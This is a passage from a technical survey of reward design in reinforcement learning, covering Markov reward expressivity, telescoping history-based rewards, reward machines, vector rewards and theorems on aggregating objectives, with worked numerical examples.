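In Abel and colleagues' example, Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. In one environment, action 1 keeps Bob where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state, so if he does what Alice wants, he ends up staying on the left. In the other environment the effects are reversed, so he ends up staying on the right. If rewards depend only on the state, the left state must have a higher reward than the right in the first environment and a lower one in the second.

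The example relies on that restriction, because a reward that could also depend on the action could reward Bob for the prescribed actions. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards, and one arises when the order over policies allows ties. Suppose Alice prefers taking at both shelves to taking at one, prefers taking at one to taking at neither, and is indifferent between taking only at *a* and taking only at *b*. If Bob visits each shelf once, the extra rewards for taking at *a* and at *b* must be equal. If he visits shelf *a* twice on average and shelf *b* once, the extra reward at *a* must be half the one at *b*. Both conditions hold only if both extra rewards are zero, which would make all the policies tie.

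### How often random sets fail

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the algorithm on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and random rules of movement, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of movement, the size of the sets and how much the acceptable policies differed.

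In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward that expressed them. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the sets grew larger, and in many cases a reward existed for the range version but not for the equal one. To vary how alike the policies were, Abel and colleagues started from one random policy and made others by changing its action in each state with a given probability. Fewer sets were expressible as that probability rose. They call this perhaps the most striking trend, but caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

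The free-choice rule explains why a reward often cannot single out a set of dissimilar policies. If two optimal policies differ in two or more states, the agent can also mix their choices, which makes at least two more policies optimal. A set of exactly two policies is therefore expressible in the equal sense only if the policies differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs from only 8 of the other 80 in a single state, so at most 10% of randomly chosen pairs are expressible in this sense. With three actions, the limit is 50% for two states and less than 2% for six.

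Abel and colleagues take their results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just manufactured corner cases. The experiment does show that such tasks arise without special construction, but it provides little evidence about how often a reward will fail to express the goals people actually have. Random sets are chosen without regard to what their policies achieve, and the share of expressible pairs approaches zero as the number of states grows, regardless of what people want.

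Real goals usually follow a pattern, but a Markov reward can't express every pattern. A reward of −1 per step expresses "take any shortest route to the exit", even though that goal may allow thousands of policies that differ in many states. But suppose someone wants an agent to fill in a form in either metric or imperial units, not a mixture. If the state records only the current field, no Markov reward can make only the all-metric and all-imperial policies optimal.

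## Giving the agent a memory of what it has already obtained

For most of the goals that a Markov reward could not represent, the correct reward at some step depended on what the agent had done earlier. The obvious solution is to let the reward depend on the history. A scalar reward can then represent any preference that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, however strongly the items interact.

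### Paying out each change in utility

Let *h*ₜ be the history after *t* steps, with *h*₀ the empty history. The reward that Bowling and colleagues use is the change in utility at each step, *r*ₜ = *u*(*h*ₜ) − *u*(*h*ₜ₋₁). Over a run of *n* steps, these rewards add up to

[*u*(*h*₁) − *u*(*h*₀)] + [*u*(*h*₂) − *u*(*h*₁)] + … + [*u*(*h*ₙ) − *u*(*h*ₙ₋₁)] = *u*(*h*ₙ) − *u*(*h*₀).

Every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). The remaining *u*(*h*₀) is the same for every policy, so in every run the return equals the utility of the finished history, up to a constant. The same is true of the averages over runs, so the expected return ranks all policies and all lotteries as the designer does.

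The utilities of unfinished histories cancel whatever their values, so the designer can choose them freely. Setting them all to zero delays the whole reward until the last step, as in chess, while other choices reward progress earlier. But the designer can't reward progress without also penalizing its loss. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who prepares for a marathon by trying to beat the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, the best strategy is to slow down and speed up again forever. Likewise, an agent that received 4 whenever it picked up the dictionary's second volume, and lost nothing by putting it back, could keep collecting reward by lifting and replacing the same book. The telescoping reward prevents this because it subtracts 4 when the agent puts the book back.

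### Four memory states at the shelves

At the two shelves, the agent only needs to remember which items it has. That gives four memory states, with these rewards for picking up an item:

| memory before | item taken | memory after | mild complements | strict complements | exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | *a* | *a* | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| nothing | *b* | *b* | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| *a* | *b* | both | 4 | 4 | −1 |
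| *b* | *a* | both | 4 | 4 | −1 |

The last row matters only if the agent can pass the shelves in either order. Taking both items now has a return of 1 + 4 = 5 for mild complements and 1 − 1 = 0 for exclusion. Each bundle's return equals its utility, so expected return also correctly ranks the coin flips that no sum of separate rewards could.

Both the agent and the program that computes the reward need this memory. Suppose each attempt to take an item fails half the time, and the designer has the exclusion preferences. If the agent's input includes what it has already obtained, it can try shelf *a*, then try shelf *b* only if the first attempt failed. This gives it exactly one item in 3/4 of its runs. If its input includes only the current shelf, its second choice cannot depend on whether the first attempt worked, and no policy gives it exactly one item in more than half of its runs.

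A similarly small memory works for the exclusive choice, where Alice accepts only the policies in which Bob uses a different action in each of two alternating states. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves this example with a simple procedure for constructing a new state. A state that records Bob's previous action works. Alice can then give a reward of 1 whenever his action differs from the one before and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies earn 1 on every step after the first, and Bob can never recover a point he loses by repeating an action. For the form with metric or imperial units, the designer can instead reward each field that matches the previous one.

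### Adjusting for a discount

If the agent discounts later rewards, the sum no longer telescopes, because the two copies of each intermediate utility have different weights. The designer can cancel the discount by dividing the reward at step *t* by γᵗ⁻¹. With a discount of 0.9, the reward for the second volume of the dictionary becomes 4/0.9, or about 4.44. The reward now depends on the time as well as the items, so the memory must also record the time step, and the rewards can become huge. With a discount of 0.99, the thousandth step needs a reward about 23,000 times as large as the change in utility.

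Another option, which doesn't need a clock, is to set *r*ₜ = γ·*u*(*h*ₜ) − *u*(*h*ₜ₋₁). The sum telescopes again, to γⁿ·*u*(*h*ₙ) − *u*(*h*₀). At the shelves every run has two steps, so all the bundles shrink by the same factor, 0.81, and the preferences don't change. But when run lengths vary, this reward favors bundles that can be collected quickly. A bundle worth 5 that takes 30 steps to collect would count for only 0.21, less than a bundle worth 1 that takes two steps.

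If every run ends, the simplest solution is not to discount. Similarly, when the designer and the agent are separate, Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply any discounts before sending the rewards, and the agent just adds them up.

### Reward machines

Remembering the full history is rarely practical, so researchers look for a summary that is just large enough. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as events occur. In its simple form, a reward machine consists of a starting state and two rules,

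*u*′ = δᵤ(*u*, σ) and *r* = δᵣ(*u*, σ),

where *u* here stands for the machine's current state, not a utility, and σ is the set of events that have just happened. The first rule gives the next state and the second gives the reward. A separate labelling function detects the events. The table for the shelves is a reward machine with four states.

In one of their examples, which has the same structure, a robot in an office has to deliver both coffee and mail. Its machine records whether it has nothing, only the coffee, only the mail, or both, and the robot is rewarded for delivery only when it has both. The rewards depend on the past if the state is just the robot's location, but they are Markov if the state also includes the machine's state. A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward, so ordinary rewards are a special case.

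A reward machine can't count without limit because it has finitely many states. It can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions describe, such as sequences, loops and conditions. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends reward machines to goals that involve counting. The limit doesn't matter for a fixed set of items, since no count can exceed the number of items.

### One learning algorithm, step by step

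An agent can run ordinary Q-learning on the combined state, estimating the return for each action in each pair of location and memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues speed this up by giving the agent the machine's rules. After every step, their algorithm also calculates the reward the same step would have given from every other memory state. In the dictionary example, there is no discount, all estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

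1. At shelf *a*, the agent has nothing and leaves the item, because it sometimes acts at random to explore. The machine stays in "nothing" and pays 0.
2. At shelf *b*, the agent takes the item. The labelling function reports this, and the machine moves to "*b*" and pays 1.
3. The algorithm applies the machine's rules to the other memory states. With *a* in memory, the same event would have led to "both" and paid 4.
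4. It updates both estimates. Taking *b* with nothing in memory rises from 0 to 0.5, and taking *b* with *a* in memory rises from 0 to 2.
5. In the next run, the agent takes *a*. The target is the reward of 1 plus the best estimate at shelf *b* with *a* in memory, which is 2. The estimate for taking *a* rises to 1.5.

Without steps 3 and 4, the agent would still have learned nothing about the second volume's value to someone who has the first, and the last estimate would be only 0.5. The change adds two lines to Q-learning, and the modified algorithm still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every combined state infinitely often. For the designer with the exclusion preferences, the agent would learn from a run in which it took only one item that having both is bad.

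The shortcut assumes that the memory doesn't affect what physically happens. If a robot carrying the padlock has no hand free for the key, you can't tell from a run with empty hands whether it could have picked up the key while carrying the padlock. In that case, the environment's state should include what the robot is carrying.

A related method, QR-Max, learns the environment's dynamics once and reuses them for every memory state. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), it needed 10 to 100 times less experience than the comparison methods in tests that combined five maps with seven reward machines.

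Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried splitting the task into subtasks, one for each move between memory states. An agent trained this way often learns quickly but can settle on a worse policy. Asked to fetch coffee and take it to the office, it learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even if a slightly more distant one is much closer to the office. The reward is correct, but the agent learns each subtask separately and so ignores how its choice of machine affects the trip to the office.

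### Running totals and homeostasis

For some goals, the memory can be a single running total. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this total the stock. The designer chooses its starting value, *c*₀, and a function *f* that scores the final total. To have an agent collect exactly three apples, the designer starts the stock at −3, adds 1 for each apple and sets *f*(*x*) = −|*x*|. The same trained agent will collect two apples if its stock starts at −2.

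This is a form of exclusion. If the stock starts at −1 and two apples are available, taking neither scores −1, taking one scores 0, and taking both scores −1. Adding 1 to every score gives 0, 1 and 0, which are exactly the utilities of the designer with the exclusion preferences.

The agent can also use the stock to handle discounting. At each step it adds the new amount *x* and divides by the discount factor, so *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ + *x*ₜ₊₁)/γ. For *f*(*x*) = −|*x*|, the reward is γ·*f*(*c*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*c*ₜ), and the discounted sum telescopes to γⁿ·*f*(*c*ₙ) − *f*(*c*₀). Multiplying the input of this *f* by γⁿ multiplies its output by γⁿ, so the first term equals *f*(γⁿ·*c*ₙ). The factor γⁿ cancels the growth from the repeated division, so γⁿ·*c*ₙ is *c*₀ plus the discounted total of the amounts. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the method works for any *f* with a suitable scaling property,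 under some technical conditions. A bonus for beating a target by a fixed margin lacks this property, so the method handles it only without discounting.

The stock can be applied to homeostasis, the way animals keep quantities such as food and water near a set level. The agent keeps one running total per need and minimises the expected distance between the totals and their targets. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water, a straight-line distance of 5. Eating enough reduces the distance by 2, and drinking enough reduces it by 1. Doing both reduces it by 5, which is more than the two separate reductions combined, so food and water are complements. Keramati and Gutkin had already designed a reward for this goal by hand in a model of animal behaviour, and the telescoping formula produces the same reward.

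The method also works with neural networks, at least in small tests. On a 4 × 4 grid with one square worth 2 and another worth −1, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained 30 agents with random starting stocks, then gave each agent specific target returns. Targets of 7, 3 and −8 produced average returns of 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87. In another experiment, estimation errors sometimes made every action look equally good, so the agents acted at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by the discount pushed their stock, which often started negative, further below zero until no available reward could offset it.

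### How much to remember

With 20 items, the designer may need a separate memory state for every bundle, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Storing the current state takes only 20 yes-or-no entries, but learning what to do in each state is difficult. On a map with 100 positions and four actions, a table with one estimate for each combination of memory state, position and action would have over 400 million entries. A neural network can generalise between similar memory states instead, but a single item can turn a good bundle into a bad one, so similar states may require opposite actions. The designer must also specify the rewards, which is hard if many of the items interact.

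Many goals need far less memory. A bidder who wanted at least ten of 20 items had to submit 184,756 bids, but an agent with the same goal needs only 11 memory states, one for each count from zero to nine and one for "ten or more". The order of events also affects how much memory the agent needs. If it passes ten padlocks and then their ten keys, it may need to remember which padlocks it took, and there are 1,024 possible sets. If each key comes right after its padlock, one yes-or-no entry is enough, because the agent can overwrite it for each new pair.

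Someone also has to decide which events to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that a reward machine without a suitable labelling function can't reward an agent even for reaching a particular location. It proposes machines that don't need a separate labelling function. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from ordinary-language descriptions of the task and connects them to what the agent sees. That helps a designer who can describe the goal but not program it, though any exclusion the description leaves out will presumably be missing from the machine too.

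The reward machine can also be inferred from behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts with all the machines consistent with a policy's behaviour so far, then chooses further histories to test. A well-chosen pair of histories can eliminate half of the remaining candidates. Without such choices, the number of histories to check becomes a bottleneck.

If nobody supplies the memory, the agent has to learn what to remember, typically with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which the reward marks the moments when the memory should change from those in which it doesn't. Tasks with complements can be of either kind. If a padlock alone is worth −1, picking it up changes the reward at once.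 If it is worth 0, as under free disposal, the telescoping reward for picking it up is also 0, and nothing indicates that the padlock matters until the agent happens to find the key.

Errors in the memory cause errors in the outcome. If a sensor misses one pick-up in ten, an agent meant to collect exactly one of the two items will take the second by mistake in one run out of ten.

### Habits and the smallest sufficient memory

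Economists face the same problem with habits. Koopmans excluded complementarity between periods by assumption, but someone's enjoyment of a good often depends on how much they are used to. A common solution is a habit stock, a number that summarises past consumption. Suppose the utility of consuming *c* today is √(*c* − *h*), where the habit *h* is half of yesterday's consumption. If the person consumed nothing yesterday, raising today's consumption from 16 to 25 adds √25 − √16 = 1. If they consumed 32, the habit is 16 and the same increase adds √9 − √0 = 3. Consuming more yesterday lowers today's utility but makes an extra unit today more valuable, so consumption on the two days is complementary. A Markov reward can represent this if the state includes the habit stock.

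Habit models usually assume what the relevant memory is, but Haskell derives it from the preferences. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step added to both. Under Haskell's conditions, merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that still lets one evaluate plans step by step.

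We can apply this test to the shelves by scoring each plan by the utility still to be gained. For mild complements, taking *b* adds 4 if the agent has already taken *a* and 1 otherwise, so the agent has to remember whether it took *a*. For unrelated items, taking *b* adds 1 in both cases, so the agent can treat the two histories as the same. A designer can use the test to find which distinctions matter, but must first know the preferences over complete histories. Haskell also separates memory that affects what people expect from memory that affects what they want. A reward machine mainly needs the second kind, because the environment's state is supposed to contain everything relevant to prediction.

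### What happens to the reward hypothesis

Sutton's sentence mentions neither states nor the Markov property. Taken literally, it is consistent with complements and exclusions, because the agent at the shelves still receives one number per step and still maximises the expected sum. On this reading, the examples show a problem with a state that leaves out what the agent holds, not with scalar rewards. That seems correct, and it is a good reason not to conclude that goals with interactions require several reward numbers.

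But Bowling and colleagues call the hypothesis trivially true when memory is unlimited. They also note that such a reward is not "received" in the sense that the agent can compute it from what it has just observed. An agent or observer with limited memory might not be able to compute it at all. And if the state is the full history, no state occurs twice in a run, which removes most of the computational advantage that made Markov rewards attractive.

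The interesting version, which lies in between, is that the goals people care about depend on the past only through a few facts that an agent can track. This could be false, and no theorem about preferences settles it. It is plausible for a delivery robot, which can easily keep a list of what it carries, but less obviously so for goals such as treating people fairly, where almost anything in the past might matter. Abel and Ho accordingly list the temporal logic behind reward machines as a separate language for goals, more expressive than Markov rewards.

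An agent with memory also still maximises an expected value. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward based on the stock can reproduce an objective that isn't an expected utility. Their example is a designer who finds any chance of a negative total unacceptable, however small. For runs of limited length without discounting, their method can optimise this objective because it tracks the whole probability distribution of returns instead of the average. The designer who accepts no risk of a padlock without its key has the same kind of goal.

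## Vector rewards and weighted sums

A designer can give the agent several rewards at each step, one for each thing that matters, instead of giving it a memory. A delivery robot might receive one number for parcels delivered and another for energy used. The agent then has a total for each reward and needs a rule for trading them off. The simplest rule multiplies each total by a weight and adds the results, but this turns the vector of totals back into a single number.

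### Several returns for each policy

A multi-objective decision process has the same states, actions, transition rules, starting states and discount as an ordinary one, but its reward is a list of *k* numbers instead of a single number. Each policy π then has *k* expected returns, *J*₁(π), …, *J*ₖ(π), one for each component of the reward.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes this front from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that maximise some weighted sum with positive weights. If you plot each policy's expected returns as a point and stretch a rubber band around all the points, the policies in the convex hull lie on the upper-right part of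 the band.

Dominance assumes that more of each component is better, which rules out exclusion. Suppose the two components count items *a* and *b* at the shelves. Taking both items gives (1, 1), which dominates every other bundle, so the Pareto front contains only that bundle. A designer with the exclusion preferences would lose both policies they want before choosing any weights.

### A compromise that no weights select

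Complements cause a different problem. Suppose a drone supplies a village that has been cut off by a flood, and each run is one day. The drone can deliver a tonne of food, a tonne of water, or 0.4 tonnes of each, because changing containers takes time. The three policies have these expected returns:

- *P* = (1, 0), only food
- *Q* = (0, 1), only water
- *C* = (0.4, 0.4), some of each

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. For any weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that are not negative and not both zero, *P* scores *w*₁, *Q* scores *w*₂ and *C* scores 0.4(*w*₁ + *w*₂). The larger weight is at least the average, 0.5(*w*₁ + *w*₂), which is more than *C*'s score, so either *P* or *Q* always beats *C*. Two negative weights can put *C* ahead of *P* and *Q*, but a drone with those weights would score highest by delivering nothing.

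Someone who needs both goods might value each policy by the smaller of its two amounts. *P* and *Q* are then worth 0 and *C* is worth 0.4, so *C* is the best of the three.

This changes if the drone can mix policies. Tossing a fair coin each morning to choose between *P* and *Q* gives expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates *C*. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves more generally that, with stochastic policies, the achievable expected returns fill a convex shape with flat sides, and every policy on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a search for fair policies should include stochastic ones, because they reach outcomes that no deterministic policy can.

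But with the coin toss, food and water never arrive on the same day. If the village needs both every day, the designer has to judge each run separately rather than average over runs, and the toss is worthless. Mixing may also be impossible in practice, for instance if a regulator approves only one fixed flight plan.

Even when mixing is acceptable, no choice of weights makes the balanced policy score higher than both *P* and *Q*. With equal weights, *P*, *Q* and the coin toss all score the same, so the agent has no reason to balance the two goods. With any other weights, it prefers *P* or *Q* alone.

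### How much of the front weighted sums find

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured this effect in a small game where a submarine looks for treasure and the more valuable treasures are farther away. One reward component is the treasure's value and the other is −1 per step. The version they used has a Pareto front of ten solutions, one for each treasure. They trained agents with 11 pairs of weights, spaced 0.1 apart, and averaged the results over ten trials.

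| | solutions found | hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| True front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure, with discounted returns of (1, −1), and the farthest, with (18.61, −8.64). The treasures in between are like *C*. One of them has returns of (13.71, −8.33), but an agent that went to the farthest treasure 72% of the time and to the nearest otherwise would average about the same treasure value with a time penalty of only about 6.5, instead of 8.33. Missing these solutions therefore matters only to someone who wants one particular treasure rather than a good average.

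The Chebyshev rule measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, *P* and *Q* each fall short by 1 on one component, while *C* falls short by 0.6 on both, so the rule picks *C*. Pareto Q-learning learns a set of undominated solutions at once, without using weights.

Hypervolume, a standard measure in this field, is the area that the solutions dominate above a reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume with a fifth of the solutions, so a method can achieve a high hypervolume and still miss every compromise.

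The result did not hold in their other environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes. There the weighted sum had a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 49.0 for Chebyshev, and found more solutions (12 against 9 in the results table, 14 against 11 in the text). Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of states. A rule that can in principle select policies like *C* may still fail to find them, and Shah and Jeewa note that Chebyshev learning is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy.

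### When one Markov reward can replace the vector

A designer could also look for a new scalar reward that isn't a weighted sum of the old ones. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that this does not help if the reward has to rank every policy correctly. They consider any rule that ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, by their expected returns *J*₁, …, *J*ₖ. The scalar reward has to give the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount. Their Theorem 1 states that if any Markov reward does this, then so does

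*R* = *w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ

for some fixed weights, which may be zero or negative.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by expected visits, so it is linear in those visits. Two policies with the same *J*₁, …, *J*ₖ are equally good under the rule, so they must have the same return under the new reward. The new return can therefore change only when at least one of *J*₁, …, *J*ₖ changes. Linear algebra then implies that the new return is a weighted sum of *J*₁, …, *J*ₖ, plus a constant.

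The theorem would fail if it covered only deterministic policies. Suppose *P*, *Q* and *C* are three actions in a single state, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for *C* and 0 for the others. This reward is not a weighted sum of food and water, yet it ranks the three policies by the smaller of their food and water amounts. The ranking fails only when the agent can randomise, because a coin toss between *P* and *Q* has a smaller amount of 0.5 but gets a reward of 0. So a scalar reward can make *C* optimal, as it can any deterministic policy, but the designer has to know beforehand that *C* is the right choice.

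### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their result to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about groups of people. Suppose that the preferences of each member and of the group over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Theorem 1 has the same form, with reward components in place of members. It needed a separate proof because there can be infinitely many possible histories, and because the policies in a given environment produce only some of the lotteries over them.

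Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, explains why the weights can be negative. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the condition about shared indifference allows the group to prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

Related theorems, based on axioms from Debreu, allow the group's score to be the sum of a power of each member's utility. With square roots, *P* and *Q* score 1 and *C* scores 2√0.4, or about 1.26, so *C* wins. Like a weighted sum, this score adds separate terms for food and water. A weighted sum therefore rejects *C* because its terms are linear, which gives the tenth unit of food as much weight as the first. According to Pitis, Harsanyi's theorem requires linear terms only because it assumes that the members' utilities and the group's all rank lotteries by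 expected value.

The same doubt applies to that requirement, because it rules out the parent's preference for tossing a coin between Ann and Ben.

### Four rules that weights cannot reproduce

Skalse and Abate apply Theorem 1 to four common rules. The table shows how each rule ranks the drone's policies, where *F* is the fair coin toss between *P* and *Q*. It also gives the special cases in which a Markov reward can reproduce the rule.

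| rule | example | ranking | when a Markov reward works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | maximise the smaller amount | *F*, then *C*, then *P* and *Q* tied | the same component is lowest for every policy |
| Lexicographic | food first, water only to break ties | *P*, *F*, *C*, *Q* | components that vary all rank policies the same way or in exactly reversed order |
| Threshold | count how many goods reach 0.3 | *F* and *C* tied, then *P* and *Q* tied | no threshold separates any two policies |
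| Constrained | most water with at least 0.3 of food | *F*, *C*, *P*, *Q* | the components rank policies identically, or the limit never separates policies |

In each exception the rule has become trivial, usually because only one component still matters.

The lexicographic result is consistent with Fishburn's weights for finitely many bundles. Those weights fail under uncertainty, and they fail in the same way for stochastic policies, because a policy can give up a very small amount of food for much more water.

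These rules can still guide training. If a rule scores each policy by a smooth function of its expected returns, an algorithm can estimate those returns and adjust the policy to increase its score. Skalse and Abate suggest this approach for rules such as a softened version of max-min. The agent then no longer solves the standard problem of maximising a sum of scalar rewards.

### Whether balancing two returns requires memory

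Skalse and Abate illustrate their theorem with an agent that repeatedly chooses between an action worth one unit of *R*₁ and an action worth one unit of *R*₂. Under max-min, they write, the best choice may depend on how much of each the agent already has. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, so it could not express such a goal.

This intuition does not fit their definition of max-min, which uses expected returns. With a discount of 0.9, the two expected returns always add up to 10, so the best possible minimum is 5. An agent can achieve this without memory by tossing a fair coin at every step. More generally, policies without memory can reach every combination of expected returns that any policy can, according to an earlier theorem used in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024).

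The theorem is unaffected, and the example supports it for a different reason. Under a scalar Markov reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and has no memory. This example has only two such policies, always choosing the first action and always choosing the second, and both have a minimum of 0. Any Markov reward that makes the coin-tossing policy optimal must therefore make both of these optimal too.

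Memory does help if the agent is not allowed to randomise. Alternating between the two actions gives returns of about 5.3 and 4.7, which is far better under max-min than repeating either action. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a 1982 result by White that deterministic policies with memory can dominate deterministic policies without it. Memory also matters if each run has to be balanced, because an agent that chooses at random can pick one action much more often than the other in a single run.

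### Objectives with different discounts

Everything so far assumes that all the components share one discount. If they don't, even a plain sum of the returns can require memory. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount of 0.5, because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

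| plan | value |
|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But if the agent re-evaluates its options the next morning, it faces the same table and again decides to play for one more day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

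Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each objective and their combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and rank future plans the same way today and tomorrow. Suppose also that the combination is indifferent whenever all the objectives are, and that every objective affects the combination. Then no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discounts in all cases, even if the combined discount may vary with the state and action.

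Suppose two futures are equally good for play but not for work. The difference in their combined value comes entirely from work, so delaying both futures by a day multiplies that difference by work's discount factor, 0.9. If the futures differ only in play, the same delay multiplies the difference by play's discount factor, 0.5. A single discount factor for the combined value would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5, which is impossible.

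The agent can solve this by storing one extra number per objective and multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount every day. On the second morning, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Always working is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

Pitis concludes that the theorem pushes Sutton's reward hypothesis to its limits. This applies only to the Markov version of the hypothesis, because the agent with the updated weights still maximises one sum. The example also shows that the past can matter without any complementarity or exclusion, in this case because the objectives are discounted at different rates.

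### A floor and a ceiling for exclusion

Vector rewards handle exclusion better if the designer sets limits on the returns instead of maximising them. In the earlier environment, Bob alternates between a left and a right state, and Alice accepts only the two policies that use a different action in each state. Miura gives Bob a reward of (0, 0) for action 1 and (1, −1) for action 2. A policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. With a discount of 0.9, the returns are as follows.

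| policy | returns | acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | (0, 0) | no, the first is below 2 |
| 12 | (4.7, −4.7) | yes |
| 21 | (5.3, −5.3) | yes |
| 22 | (10, −10) | no, the second is below −8 |

The second component is the first with its sign reversed. Together, the two limits require the discounted number of times Bob takes action 2 to be between 2 and 8. The exclusion requires both a minimum and a maximum on this number, which a single minimum cannot provide.

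Miura proves that for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, a vector reward with a minimum return for each component can separate them from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. The reward may need as many components as there are unacceptable policies.

The guarantee holds only for deterministic policies. If Bob tosses a fair coin at every step, his returns are (5, −5), so he passes both tests, although he takes the same action twice in a row half the time. Changing the rewards or limits wouldn't help. His expected visits to each state and action are the average of those for 12 and 21, so he meets every minimum that both of them meet. An agent that learns stochastic policies could satisfy Alice's limits without doing what she wants.

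### Seventeen ways to state an objective

More flexible ways of specifying an objective can express more goals. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 specification methods, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic formulas. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods, they prove whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can.

If the designer may apply any function to the vector of expected returns, a vector reward can express any numerical score that depends only on how often the agent makes each transition, including one that accepts policies 12 and 21 and rejects the coin toss. But this construction uses a separate reward component for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 40,000 components on a map with 100 positions and four actions. The vector then only records how often the agent makes each transition, so the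 designer has to specify the goal entirely through the function.

If the function applies to each run's totals instead, several rewards can express no more than a single reward can. The designer can choose a single reward that gives every history a different return, so the function can assign each history any value. At the shelves, giving 1 for item *a* and 2 for item *b* produces totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four bundles. A function that maps these to 0, 1, 1 and 0 gives the exclusion preferences. Subramani and colleagues caution that this result relies on allowing arbitrary functions, which may be neither smooth nor increasing.

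Some rankings of vectors, such as a lexicographic ranking of continuously varying returns, cannot be represented by any numerical score. But no rule based on expected returns can distinguish two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches.

Subramani and colleagues found no approach that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines can express rankings that a non-linear function of a single expected return cannot, and vice versa. They suspect that the most expressive approaches are intractable in general, but did not study how hard each one is to optimise.

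### A vector still needs a rule for choosing

Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that one number cannot capture a goal with several parts. Their example is a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. It does seem hard to say how many minutes of delay are as bad as a small increase in crash risk.

Listing the three quantities separately doesn't answer that question, though. The taxi still has to choose a speed, so it needs a rule for comparing the vectors. If the rule ranks all lotteries over histories and satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single utility represents it. The vector may be convenient, for example because the designer can change the weights later, but a scalar reward with enough memory could express the same preferences. A rule that no single utility represents must violate at least one of the axioms.

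The rules violate different axioms. Dominance alone violates completeness because it doesn't rank *P*, *Q* and *C* against each other. A lexicographic rule violates continuity, the axiom Melvin Hausner dropped in 1953 to develop a theory of multidimensional utility. Max-min violates independence when it applies to expected returns. It ranks *C* above *P* because their minimums are 0.4 and 0. But if a coin toss replaces each of them with *Q* half the time, the expected returns become (0.2, 0.7) for *C* and (0.5, 0.5) for *P*, which reverses the ranking.

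Constrained problems are the most common case in practice. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent moves left or right twice, giving four possible histories.

| history | total *r*₁ | total *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

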